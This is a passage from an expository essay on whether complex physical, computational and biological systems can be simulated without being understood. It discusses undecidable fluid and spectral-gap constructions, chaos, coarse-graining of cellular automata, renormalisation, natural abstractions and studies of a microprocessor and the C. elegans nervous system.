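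Limited memory also removes undecidability in the strict sense. A closed machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states. If it follows a fixed rule, then within 2ⁿ steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. An observer who waited long enough could always find out which, although with 400 bits this could take more steps than the whole universe has had time to perform. So when physicists prove that a question about matter is undecidable, the proof always concerns an idealised system with unlimited size or precision.

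### Particles and fluids that compute

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle, moving in three dimensions under suitable forces, can imitate any Turing machine. Even when its starting point and the forces on it are known exactly, no algorithm can answer every question about where it will eventually go. *Towards a fluid computer* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2024) explains Moore's encoding for this kind of result, which stores the machine's whole tape in the position of one point in a square.

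Cut the tape just to the left of the cell that the machine is reading. Take the symbols to the left of the cut, starting with the nearest, and use them as the digits of a number x in base 3, writing a 2 for every 1 on the tape. Do the same on the right to get a number y. Suppose the tape has 1, 1 to the left of the cut and 1, 0, 1 to the right, with 0s everywhere else. Then

x = 2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9 and y = 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 20/27.

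When the machine moves one cell to the right, the 1 it was reading crosses the cut. The new x is 26/27, a third of the old x plus 2/3, and the new y is 2/9, three times the old y minus 2. A few extra digits can hold the machine's internal state. Each step of the machine therefore stretches some rectangular blocks of the square in one direction, squeezes them by the same factor in the other, and moves them elsewhere.

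Stretching and squeezing by the same factor leaves the area unchanged, much as an incompressible fluid keeps its volume. In 2021 Cardona, Miranda, Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas used this to design a fluid flow that computes. They smoothed the jumping blocks into a continuous rearrangement of a disc. Then they constructed a flow that carries each particle away from the disc and back to the place where the rearrangement puts it, so each lap carries out one step of the computation. The machine halts if and only if a particle that starts at a certain point eventually enters a certain region. The flow is steady, meaning that the velocity at any given place never changes, but the particle's path is hard to foresee.

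This fluid is very different from everyday fluids because it has no viscosity and fills a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry the mathematicians adapted to the flow. They also found a flow that computes in ordinary flat space, but it has infinite energy.

Viscosity could disrupt these computations, because friction slows a fluid down. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) shows that a viscous fluid starting with the velocities of the computing flow imitates the machine for only a finite number of steps. Starting the fluid faster gives more steps, but the energy needed grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

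Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, got round this with a steady flow that viscosity doesn't affect. The Navier-Stokes equations for a viscous, incompressible fluid include

∂X/∂t + ∇_X X − νΔX = −∇p,

where X is the velocity, t the time, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. Friction enters only through the term νΔX. The researchers used flows for which ΔX is exactly zero, so the term vanishes and the same flow solves the equations at any viscosity. They still had to deform the geometry of the space, generally by a lot, and nobody knows whether viscous flows that change over time can compute in the same way.

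The new flow is also as fragile as the frictionless ones, because its encoding depends on extremely small distances. If the square is a metre wide, the symbol in the fortieth cell from the cut changes the position of the point by 2/3⁴⁰ of a metre, about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. A real fluid consists of molecules, so it has no positions that fine. According to a theorem cited by Cardona and colleagues, a cleverer design can't fix this, because no system on a space of finite extent can stay Turing complete under small disturbances.

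These results show that the equations of fluid motion do not themselves rule out universal computation, but they are little evidence about actual streams or oceans. There is also little evidence about other natural systems of this kind. Cardona and colleagues knew of no research on whether planets moving under gravity can simulate a Turing machine.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a stream to compute something. In a laptop, engineers have decided which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) points out that nobody has made such a decision for a turbulent flow or a brain, and shows that a universal system carries out infinitely many different computations, depending on how one decodes its states. Someone who is free to choose the decoding can find a computation in many things. The middle claim is easier to test if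 we ask about behaviour that people already care about, such as whether the stream will flood, but the fluid constructions do not address that question.

### The spectral gap

The undecidability result closest to ordinary physics concerns solid materials. Physicists often model a material as a chain or grid of particles. Each particle has a fixed number of possible states and interacts with its neighbours in the same way everywhere. Quantum mechanics allows the material only certain energies, and the spectral gap is the difference between the lowest two. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the material grows. It is gapless if, as it grows, the energies just above the lowest merge into a continuous band. Whether a material is gapped or gapless affects how strongly its distant parts depend on each other, and is central to changes between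 quantum phases of matter.

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can take a description of the interactions in a two-dimensional grid and always determine whether the material is gapped. In 2020 Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and Perez-Garcia proved the same for one-dimensional chains, which was a surprise because chains are usually much easier to analyse. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) clearly explains how the 2020 proof encodes a halting problem in a chain.

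The binary digits of a number in the interactions encode the program, and a quantum procedure reads them out. Other interactions add energy wherever neighbouring particles break the rules of a universal Turing machine, so the lowest-energy state of the particles records the machine running that program correctly. A further interaction adds energy if the machine runs out of room before it halts. Halting and non-halting programs therefore lead to different lowest energies, but the difference is only about 1/t² for a run of t steps, so it approaches zero in long chains.

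The proof makes the difference grow instead by letting the chain split into segments, separated by markers, each with its own copy of the computation. A segment with just enough room for the machine to halt lowers the total energy very slightly. If the program halts, a long chain can contain a huge number of these segments, so its energy falls without limit as the chain grows. If the program never halts, splitting the chain doesn't lower the energy, which, after an adjustment, stays at 1 or above.

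The last step adds two simple, well-understood materials, one gapped and one gapless. The gapped material has a lowest energy of 0. The proof ties the gapless material to the computation, so that this material can appear only at the computation's energy or higher. If the program never halts, the gapped material has the lower energy and the whole chain has a gap of at least 1. If the program halts, the computation's energy drops below 0, the gapless material has the lower energy, and the chain is gapless. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a chain is gapped would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

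Strictly, these results apply to infinitely long chains, but they suggest a practical danger for people who study finite samples. The record five-state machine in the previous section uses more than 12,000 tape cells before it halts. If each particle held one cell, a chain that encoded this machine would look gapped at every length up to about 12,000 particles, and no measurement on these short chains would warn that longer ones lose the gap.

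*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about the kagome antiferromagnet, a model of a magnet whose particles sit on a lattice of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations first gave strong evidence that the model has a spectral gap, but later ones found signs that it doesn't, and the question is still open. This may have nothing to do with undecidability, since a single model has a single answer and the simulations may simply be too small.

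Xu and colleagues also study an infinite material with no edges, since the gap of a finite sample can depend on its edges. Their bulk gap is, roughly, the least energy that a local disturbance requires in such a material. They give an algorithm that produces proven upper limits on the bulk gap, which get arbitrarily close to the true value. For the kagome antiferromagnet, it gives an upper limit of 0.94 times the interaction strength.

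They then prove that no general algorithm can do the same from below. This follows from the halting problem. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but no amount of waiting proves that a program will run for ever. In the chains they construct, a program that halts makes the gap zero. The upper limits then fall towards zero, but nobody can work out in advance how much computing it will take to get close. A physicist could have a program that is certain to approach the right answer but no general way of knowing how near it is, so it is hard to call the program a simulation that is accurate enough for the question.

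### The effect of a small extra term

The 2020 construction depends on an exact cancellation. Each marker between segments adds half a unit of energy, and each segment takes half a unit away. The slight benefit left over favours splitting the chain in the right places. For a segment of w particles, this benefit is at most 1/2 raised to the power 2ʷ, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁸ of a unit for ten particles.

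Castilla-Castellano and Lucia changed the energy penalty for a marker from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. However small ε is, it outweighs the benefit in every segment beyond a certain length. A program that needs a longer segment to halt then has the same effect on the chain as a program that never halts. Whether the chain is gapped is therefore no longer undecidable, because one can find out by calculating the lowest energies of chains up to that length, which is a finite task. By their formula, if ε is 10⁻³⁰ of a unit, it is enough to check chains of up to seven particles.

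No laboratory could set an energy precisely enough to rule out an error of 10⁻³⁰ of a unit, so we should not expect to find the 2020 chain's undecidability in a real material. Xu and colleagues built their chains from the 2020 ones, so the same small term would probably make their proof fail too.

Other results of this kind may be less delicate. The two-dimensional proof amplifies the energy difference with a Robinson tiling, a set of tiles that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats and that contains squares of larger and larger sizes. Copies of the computation run along the squares. The proof doesn't rely on a single balance of energies, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia say it is unclear whether any small change would have a similar effect. Two years earlier, in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024), they had shown that undecidability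 survives in two dimensions even if the interactions have to look the same after a quarter turn, as many realistic ones do. They admitted in the same paper that models from undecidability proofs are "often convoluted" and not close to those that occur in nature.

Even for chains, the 2026 proof covers one family of materials and one kind of added term. Another family might resist it. On the other hand, mathematicians have completely solved the gap problem for one simple class of chains whose particles have only two states, while the undecidable chains need particles with a great many states. The problem may always be decidable below some number of states, but nobody has found that number.

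### Noise and memory

Noise has the same effect on Moore's point in a square as the extra term has on the chain. If random disturbances blur a position by one part in a billion, only about a billion positions along a line remain distinguishable, so a position can store about 30 bits, less than four typed letters take up.

*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), by Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, makes this idea more precise. A Turing-complete dynamical system loses that property once noise acts on it. If the noise isn't itself complicated, a computer can work out the system's long-run statistics in reasonable time, down to the level of the noise. They conjecture that a noisy system has roughly the power of a computer with M bits of memory, where 2ᴹ is the number of states that can still be reliably distinguished. They add that this is hard to state exactly for systems in general.

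If the conjecture is right, noise limits a physical system's memory but still leaves plenty of room for complexity. A phone is subject to noise too, and it has billions of bits. Lloyd explains that ordinary computers are reliable because they store each bit redundantly, using billions of electrons, so a few stray ones make no difference. A machine can also detect and correct its errors, as long as it has a supply of energy and somewhere to put the waste heat. Noise therefore rules out schemes that store an endless tape in the decimal places of one position, but it doesn't prevent ordinary digital programs from running.

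A natural system that computed robustly would presumably also need states that stay distinct when the system is jostled, and a source of energy to keep them distinct. Living things have both. Cells store their genes in a small alphabet of separate chemical units and use energy to correct copying mistakes. Wolpert and Korbel's examples of natural computers include brains, insect colonies, networks of genes and the ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins. A turbulent stream has a huge number of moving parts, so in principle it has a large memory, but nobody has shown that it uses this memory for any lasting computation. If nature contains behaviour that people can simulate but cannot understand, biology seems to be the best place to look for it.

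Finite size and noise weaken the case for undecidability in physical systems more than the case for behaviour that can be simulated but not understood. They make every question answerable in principle, even if the calculation might take longer than the age of the universe, but they don't make the answer easy to explain. A dosing program running on a chip with a few million bits is finite, decidable and protected from noise, yet a doctor may still have no usable explanation of what it does.

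### Chaos

People often treat chaos as the standard example of behaviour too complex to understand. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose the uncertainty at the start is δ and grows by a factor of e to the power λt in a time t. It reaches some larger size Δ, at which the forecast is useless, after a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

This is the prediction horizon, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast the uncertainty grows. If errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 °C and can tolerate one of 3.2 °C has a horizon of five doublings, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the horizon to thirty days.

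These figures are invented, but the ten days are realistic. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. They argue that no amount of intelligence could remove this limit, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to measure the starting conditions perfectly, and chaos can amplify uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about things we can see.

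A chaotic system can be very easy to understand, including why it is unpredictable. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step deletes the first digit after the point and moves the others one place to the left. Someone who knows only the first 30 binary digits of the starting number can therefore predict the early steps well, but knows nothing about where the number will be after 30 steps.

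Rule 30, by contrast, has no uncertainty that could grow. It is hard to predict only because there seems to be no shortcut for computing its behaviour. Universal computation doesn't require chaos. Cardona and colleagues report that most known universal Turing machines have positive topological entropy, a common measure of chaos, but some have zero.

Forecasters fail to predict the weather a month ahead because they lack information, and a better theory of the atmosphere would not supply it. This is a failure to simulate, so it isn't an example of behaviour that people can simulate without understanding.

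Whether we can simulate a chaotic system depends on what we want to know about it. A weather model can't predict the weather on a particular afternoon two months away, but it may get the season's average temperature and rainfall right, which is accurate enough for many purposes. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems are often predictable. In other chaotic systems, even the averages may be impossible to forecast, because the statistics drift unpredictably or because the system can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how it starts. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic remains an open question.

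## When does a coarser description make a complex system understandable?

The most general argument against the middle claim is that people rarely need every detail of a system, and simpler laws often hold at larger scales. A weather model, for example, can be useful even if it gets only the season's averages right. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that merges states and drops detail. The standard example is the step from the motion of molecules to the gas law.

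In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) calls Wolfram's message about irreducibility misleading, because how complex a system seems depends on the level at which it is described. He argues that irreducibility only "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables and control parameters." He cites an experiment in which the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automata, but their results support a weaker claim.

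### Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiment

A physical model is usually correct only down to some level of detail, so there is little point in using it to make finer predictions. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld start from this observation and ask whether a cellular automaton can follow a simple rule at a larger scale even when the only way to predict its individual cells is to simulate every step.

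They cut the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection P, which turns each block into a single coarse cell. Several different blocks become the same coarse cell, so information is lost. They then look for a rule B that the coarse cells obey by themselves. If A is the original rule and a is the starting row, the requirement is

P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a))

for every possible a, where Aᴺ means N steps of A. In words, running the original for N steps and then coarse-graining must give the same row as coarse-graining first and then running B for one step. If this holds for one step of B, it holds for any number of steps, so someone interested only in the coarse cells can forget about A altogether. Israeli and Goldenfeld accept no approximations. Whenever P merges two blocks, it must also merge whatever those blocks turn into, and most choices of P fail this test.

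The cellular automaton rule 146 has a simpler coarse description, even though it belongs to class 3 and its patterns look random. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the cell and its two neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise it becomes 0. Suppose each block of three cells is replaced by one coarse cell, which is 1 if the block is 111 and 0 otherwise. If one coarse step covers three original steps, the coarse cells obey rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous coarse step.

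We can check this by hand. If three neighbouring cells read 111, then the five cells above them must have read 11111. Any other way of getting the first 1 leads to a group of three that begins with 01, and such a group always gives 0. By the same argument there must have been seven 1s two steps earlier and nine 1s three steps earlier. Nine cells make three whole blocks. So a block reads 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks read 111 at the start, and that is rule 128. For example:

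```
              rule 146              coarse cells
step 0    000 111 111 111 000        0 1 1 1 0
step 1    001 011 111 110 100
step 2    010 001 111 100 010
step 3    101 010 111 010 101        0 0 1 0 0
```

Rule 128 correctly describes how solid runs of 1s shrink from both ends. The irregular texture around them, which makes rule 146 look complex, is reduced to coarse 0s. A small change to that texture can spread for ever through rule 146's detailed pattern without ever showing in the coarse one.

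Coarse-grainings that drop only details with no lasting effect remove much less. According to *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the longer paper on the experiment, rule 146 has 2,048 possible blocks of eleven cells, and a coarse-graining of this kind removes 652 of them. The same paper gives the example of rule 184, a toy model of one-lane traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves forward if the cell in front is empty. If we record only whether each pair of cells holds no cars, one car or two, the result follows a rule of its own, and we can see empty road, flowing traffic and jams without tracking individual cars.

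Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes.

### What the experiment leaves out

The result for rule 110, the only elementary rule that anyone has proved universal, is much less impressive. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so that sequence can appear only in the starting row. If P turns 01010 into 1 and every other block of five cells into 0, the whole row is 0 after one coarse step and stays that way, which is rule 0. From this we can predict that 01010 will not come back, which hardly anybody would want to ask, but we learn nothing else about what the automaton is computing. Israeli and Goldenfeld admit that the reduction is trivial, but they conclude from it that an irreducible system may still have an efficient predictive theory, "provided that we are willing to ask coarse-grained questions."

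They looked for a better example and found a universal automaton with 14 states per cell and a rule table they could partly fill in as they liked. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated behaviour.

The 16 rules that they could not coarse-grain were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions that come from swapping left with right or 0 with 1. They suspected that the cause was a lack of computing power rather than something deeper, but they did not know. The rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but the eight entries of the original rule determine all of it, so the table must contain many regularities that a projection could use. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a coarse-graining, whereas random rules with the same number of states as the blocks had one about once in 16 million attempts.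 From this and other numerical experiments, they argued that almost every automaton simplifies at a large enough scale, though they had no proof.

Some of those experiments count trivial reductions like rule 110's. Rule 30 can't have even a trivial reduction, because every block of cells has four possible predecessors and can therefore appear at any step.

Later searches have not settled whether the 16 difficult rules can be coarse-grained. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) replaced the original brute-force search with one that abandons a projection as soon as it breaks the consistency condition. On an ordinary laptop, they checked all coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells, which would have taken the old method about 10²⁷ years. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells,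 but none for the 16 difficult rules. They cite Witold Dzwinel and Krzysztof Magiera's 2015 paper, *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but still list the 16 rules as an open question, and they know of no way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

Coarse-graining has worked less well for quantum automata. In *Renormalisation of quantum cellular automata*, Trezzini, Bisio and Perinotti (2024) examined every one-dimensional automaton of a certain kind, using the simplest possible cells and blocks of two cells. Very few could be coarse-grained, and those few behaved simply at the larger scale. They attribute this to the small cells and blocks, which leave very little choice of what to keep in the coarser description.

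### Why physics so often allows it

Physicists have a general method, called renormalisation, for finding the laws that hold at large scales. They coarse-grain a system, work out how strongly the new, larger parts affect each other, then repeat both steps. Leo Kadanoff introduced the basic idea and Kenneth Wilson perfected it.

A long chain of tiny magnets shows how this works. Each magnet points up or down and tends to agree with its neighbours. Let t be the correlation between neighbours, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are independent. The correlation between magnets r places apart is then tʳ. If we ignore every second magnet, the rest form another chain of the same kind, in which the correlation between neighbours is

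t′ = t².

Squaring 0.9 repeatedly gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. After six rounds the chain is almost the same as a row of coin tosses. Any starting value below 1 also shrinks towards 0, so someone who looks only at the large scale does not need to know the starting value.

Physicists call the sequence of values a flow, and a value that no longer changes a fixed point. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) explains how flows account for universality, the fact that very different materials can behave in the same way at large scales, even numerically, because they flow to the same fixed point. (Universality in this sense is unrelated to universal computers.) For example, a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism contains patches of every size within which the atoms' magnetism points the same way. The same statistics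 describe variations in density when a liquid is about to become indistinguishable from its vapour, and variations in composition when two liquids are about to mix. A crude model of a magnet can therefore give correct answers about a liquid, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the liquid's molecules.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, argue that something similar explains why scientists can use models with many unknown parameters. Their simplest example is a crowd of particles on a row of sites. At every step a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites in either direction, and seven parameters set how likely each of these is. An observer can measure all seven after a single step. After many steps, only three combinations of them matter much: how fast the number of particles changes,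 how fast the crowd drifts and how fast it spreads. Many different sets of seven values give the same three numbers, and someone who observes the crowd only at this later stage can hardly tell those sets apart.

To measure this, they calculate how much a model's predictions change when a combination of parameters changes slightly. They call a combination stiff if the predictions change a lot and sloppy if they hardly change. In models of radioactive decay, signalling inside cells and a neural network, a few stiff combinations dominated and the others mattered less and less. Measuring some of the others would take about ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest. In a model of a magnet with 13 parameters, only two combinations stayed important at large scales, and these corresponded to the temperature and the magnetic field.

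Sloppiness makes prediction possible without full knowledge, but it doesn't always provide a simpler model. Machta and colleagues note that physicists can coarsen their theories systematically because a clear gap separates the scale of the parts from the scale of the observations. Many models in biology and elsewhere have no such gap. A biologist might know that a few combinations of parameters control a cell's behaviour but still have to work with all the equations.

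The pattern also depends on what scientists observe. Machta and colleagues found it in experiments on collective behaviour, and say it should not appear in experiments designed to measure one parameter at a time. This matters for altering a system, because a reaction rate that has almost no effect on a healthy cell could become important once a drug blocks another reaction.

### The bias towards simple outputs

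There is also a mathematical reason to expect simple behaviour more often than a count of the possibilities would suggest. Imagine running computer programs typed at random. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ, so an output with a short program appears far more often than one that needs a long program. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, extend this reasoning to processes that are much less powerful than a general computer. They argue that if someone picks the inputs at random, the probability of an output x is at most roughly

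P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, based on how far a standard compression method can shrink x, and a and b are constants for the process. If a is 1, each extra ten bits of complexity lowers the limit about a thousandfold.

One test of this used RNA, a chain molecule that folds into shapes. For chains of 55 units, half of all possible sequences fold into fewer than one in a thousand of the shapes. In a model of a cell's daily rhythm, with 15 adjustable parameters, half of the parameter settings produce only 2 per cent of the output patterns. The common outputs are mostly simple.

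The limit applies to each output separately, so complex outputs can still be more common as a group if there are enough of them. Dingle and colleagues also require the process itself to be simple, and they exclude processes that often produce random-looking outputs such as the digits of π. Rule 30's centre column is another such output. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have not yet determined which systems show the bias.

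More importantly, many things that people find hard to understand did not come from random inputs. For example, a deliberate search found the record five-state Busy Beaver machine. Natural selection and engineering are also searches, and they can settle on something that would be very rare in a random sample, so we can infer little from simplicity bias about how complicated their best products will be.

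### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world largely determines which simple descriptions are useful. An abstraction, in his sense, is the information about a thing that still matters far away from it. For example, a gear's speed affects the rest of the machine, while the vibrations of the gear's individual atoms have almost no effect. Wentworth conjectures that for most physical systems this information is small compared with a full description, that it roughly matches the concepts people already use, and that a wide range of other learning systems would arrive at about the same concepts.

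If he is right, the middle and strong claims are both doubtful, because a much more capable mind would mostly think in terms that people have or could learn. The chain of magnets supports the part of the hypothesis about physics. Each magnet's influence shrinks by a factor of t with each step along the chain, so almost nothing about it matters far away.

Some evidence suggests that different learning systems come to represent data in similar ways. *Invariance before structure* (2026) reports this for artificial neural networks with different designs and different random starting values, and links it to the kind of compression found in sloppy models. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that vision and language models represent data more similarly as they get better, although the match they measured was still far from perfect.

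In another example, researchers trained a network only on sequences of legal moves from the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats this as a possible case of a network discovering a coarse-grained model, but warns that there is only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves. The researchers also knew to look for a representation of the board. A concept that no human has would be much harder to find this way, so successes like this can't show that networks have no such concepts.

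Different networks may use the same concepts even when people do not. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that a trained network would misclassify them, then labelled the photographs with the network's wrong answers. The labels made no sense to people, but a new network trained on them did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned real patterns in the images that people do not see. This is evidence against the idea that useful concepts always match human ones, though people might still be able to learn what the patterns are.

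*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* reports that many cellular automaton rules have several valid coarse-grainings. It concludes that the system determines which descriptions work, but that people choose among them according to their interests. Two minds with different interests could then understand the same system in different terms and both be right.

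Most minds in our world would probably have some idea of a gear or a magnet. It is still mostly conjecture whether they would share concepts for less familiar things, where people have no concept to compare.

### When a simple description exists but nobody can find it

Even renormalisation can leave physicists unable to determine whether a material has a spectral gap. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt applied it to the two-dimensional material from the 2015 proof that the spectral gap is undecidable. Each coarse-graining step is easy to compute, and the flow always ends at one of two fixed points. One is gapped and resembles a simple magnet, and the other is gapless and resembles another standard model. But no algorithm can always determine which one a given material will reach.

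Watson and colleagues contrast this with chaotic flows, where better measurements still allow longer predictions. In the flow they study, two slightly different materials can stay arbitrarily close together and then suddenly diverge, after a number of steps that no algorithm can work out in advance, even from exact starting values.

This contradicts Sornette's view that irreducibility only reflects a failure to find the right variables, because here the right variables are known and both possible large-scale descriptions are simple. However, the result has the same limits as the spectral-gap proof it builds on, including that it requires an infinitely large material. *From "More Is Different" to Algorithmic Emergence* describes a related construction, in which Gu and colleagues encoded a cellular automaton in an infinite grid of magnets so that no general method can compute certain averages.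 These results show that coarse-graining is not guaranteed to work, but they give little reason to expect it to fail this way in a real magnet.

### Unlike parts and long memories

In practice, a useful coarser description is also harder to find when a system's parts are all different and keep information for a long time. The gas law works because collisions soon scramble any record of how a particular molecule was moving, and because molecules are interchangeable, so swapping two of them doesn't change the pressure. A computer program, by contrast, can easily stop working if two of its instructions are swapped.

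The chain of magnets has a second fixed point where t is exactly 1, because t² is then also 1. At this point, magnets a million places apart still point the same way. Computer memory behaves like this over time because it is protected against noise. A bit set today can determine what a machine does in ten years, but knowing the average of all the bits in the memory would give you almost no help in predicting it.

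Living things also depend on particular details that any average would hide. The human genome has three billion letters, and a change to just one, in the gene for part of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood), causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents.

A system with unlike parts can still have a short description. Someone can understand a word processor in terms of pages, fonts and files without knowing its millions of instructions. This description is also a coarse-graining, but it merges states by what they do rather than where they are. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that a good measure of a system's complexity would depend on whether the system needs a simple local projection or a more elaborate one.

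The word processor has a convenient coarse description partly because programmers divided it into pieces they could think about separately. Neither evolution nor the automatic process that trains a neural network has to produce something easy to describe. Biologists have still found useful units, such as genes and organs, so these can arise without a designer. But the success of coarse-graining in gases and magnets is only weak evidence that every system has such units, because the reasons it works there don't apply to all systems.

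### Which questions a simple description answers

The same system can be easy to understand for one purpose and hard for another. Sornette says that financial bubbles show warning signs, such as accelerating growth, but that these signs do not give the exact moment of a crash. The signs may be enough for a regulator deciding whether banks should hold more capital, but an investor deciding whether to sell on Tuesday needs the timing that this coarser description leaves out.

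Sornette would probably reply that the investor is asking the wrong question. That is sometimes fair, since many people want details that wouldn't help them. But the middle claim is about behaviour that matters to people, so we can't refute it by deciding that only behaviour with a simple description matters. A coarse description refutes the claim for a particular system only if it keeps whatever people need to predict, explain and alter the behaviour they care about.

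A coarser description makes gases, magnets and traffic understandable for many questions. For the drug-dosing program from the first section, its usefulness depends on the question. A rule for the average dose would be enough for the hospital's pharmacist to order next month's supply, but it would be of little use to a doctor deciding whether the dose on the screen will harm her patient.

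## Does complete access to a system make it understandable?

A doctor who wants to know when the dosing program will harm a patient could ask for a copy, run it as often as she liked, record every number it computes and change any part to see what happens. If she still couldn't understand it, it wouldn't be for lack of information. Researchers have had this much access, or nearly as much, to an old computer chip, simulations of a fly's brain and artificial neural networks.

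### A computer chip with its cover off

The MOS 6502 chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran an Atari games console. A group of enthusiasts stripped the casing from several of these chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. They mapped 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games.

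In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording used this simulation to test the methods of neuroscience. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours of an animal. They could record every transistor at once without error, which nobody can do with the neurons in a brain.

They also knew what they should find, because computer science courses teach it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. It keeps the numbers it is working on in small stores called registers and does sums in an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

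Neuroscientists often try to learn what part of a brain does by damaging it and seeing what goes wrong. Jonas and Kording did the same to every transistor in turn. They forced it to stay switched on, then checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first picture. Damaging 1,565 of the transistors changed nothing, and damaging 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one transistor too many.)

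Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". One of them might seem specific to Donkey Kong only because the other two games don't use a certain operation while starting up. A fourth game could easily use that operation too.

The other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like a brain's, but these were only a by-product of the computation. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly showed that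 the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns over time, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches memory between reading and writing, but nobody could have worked out from this how the chip runs a program.

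The study tests neuroscientists' methods, not the limits of human minds, since people designed this chip and understand it very well. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists studying the chip "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking." Better experiments would help, such as damaging the chip while it repeats a single operation. Knowing that computers contain adders would help even more, because researchers could then look for them. The data were already complete, and the main thing missing was the right idea of what to look for. Someone who fails to understand a fully recorded system may therefore be like Tycho Brahe, who had detailed records of the planets' positions but not the idea that explained them.

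A second reason to be careful with this example is that even the designers' account of the chip doesn't explain why a player in Donkey Kong dies after touching a barrel. The same chip runs all three games, so the explanation is in the game's program, as it would be for a program running on rule 110.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram about forty years ago, but knowing its neurons and their connections has not been enough to fully explain its behaviour. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that biologists have still only partly described the circuits behind the worm's behaviour and do not know what many of its neurons do. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the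 worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

Biologists know a fair amount about how the worm's sensory neurons respond to the world and how its motor neurons coordinate the muscles. They know much less about how the neurons in between jointly determine what the worm will do, according to *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025). That study reproduces the activity of the neurons mainly responsible for the worm's most common movements, which is far from simulating the whole animal.

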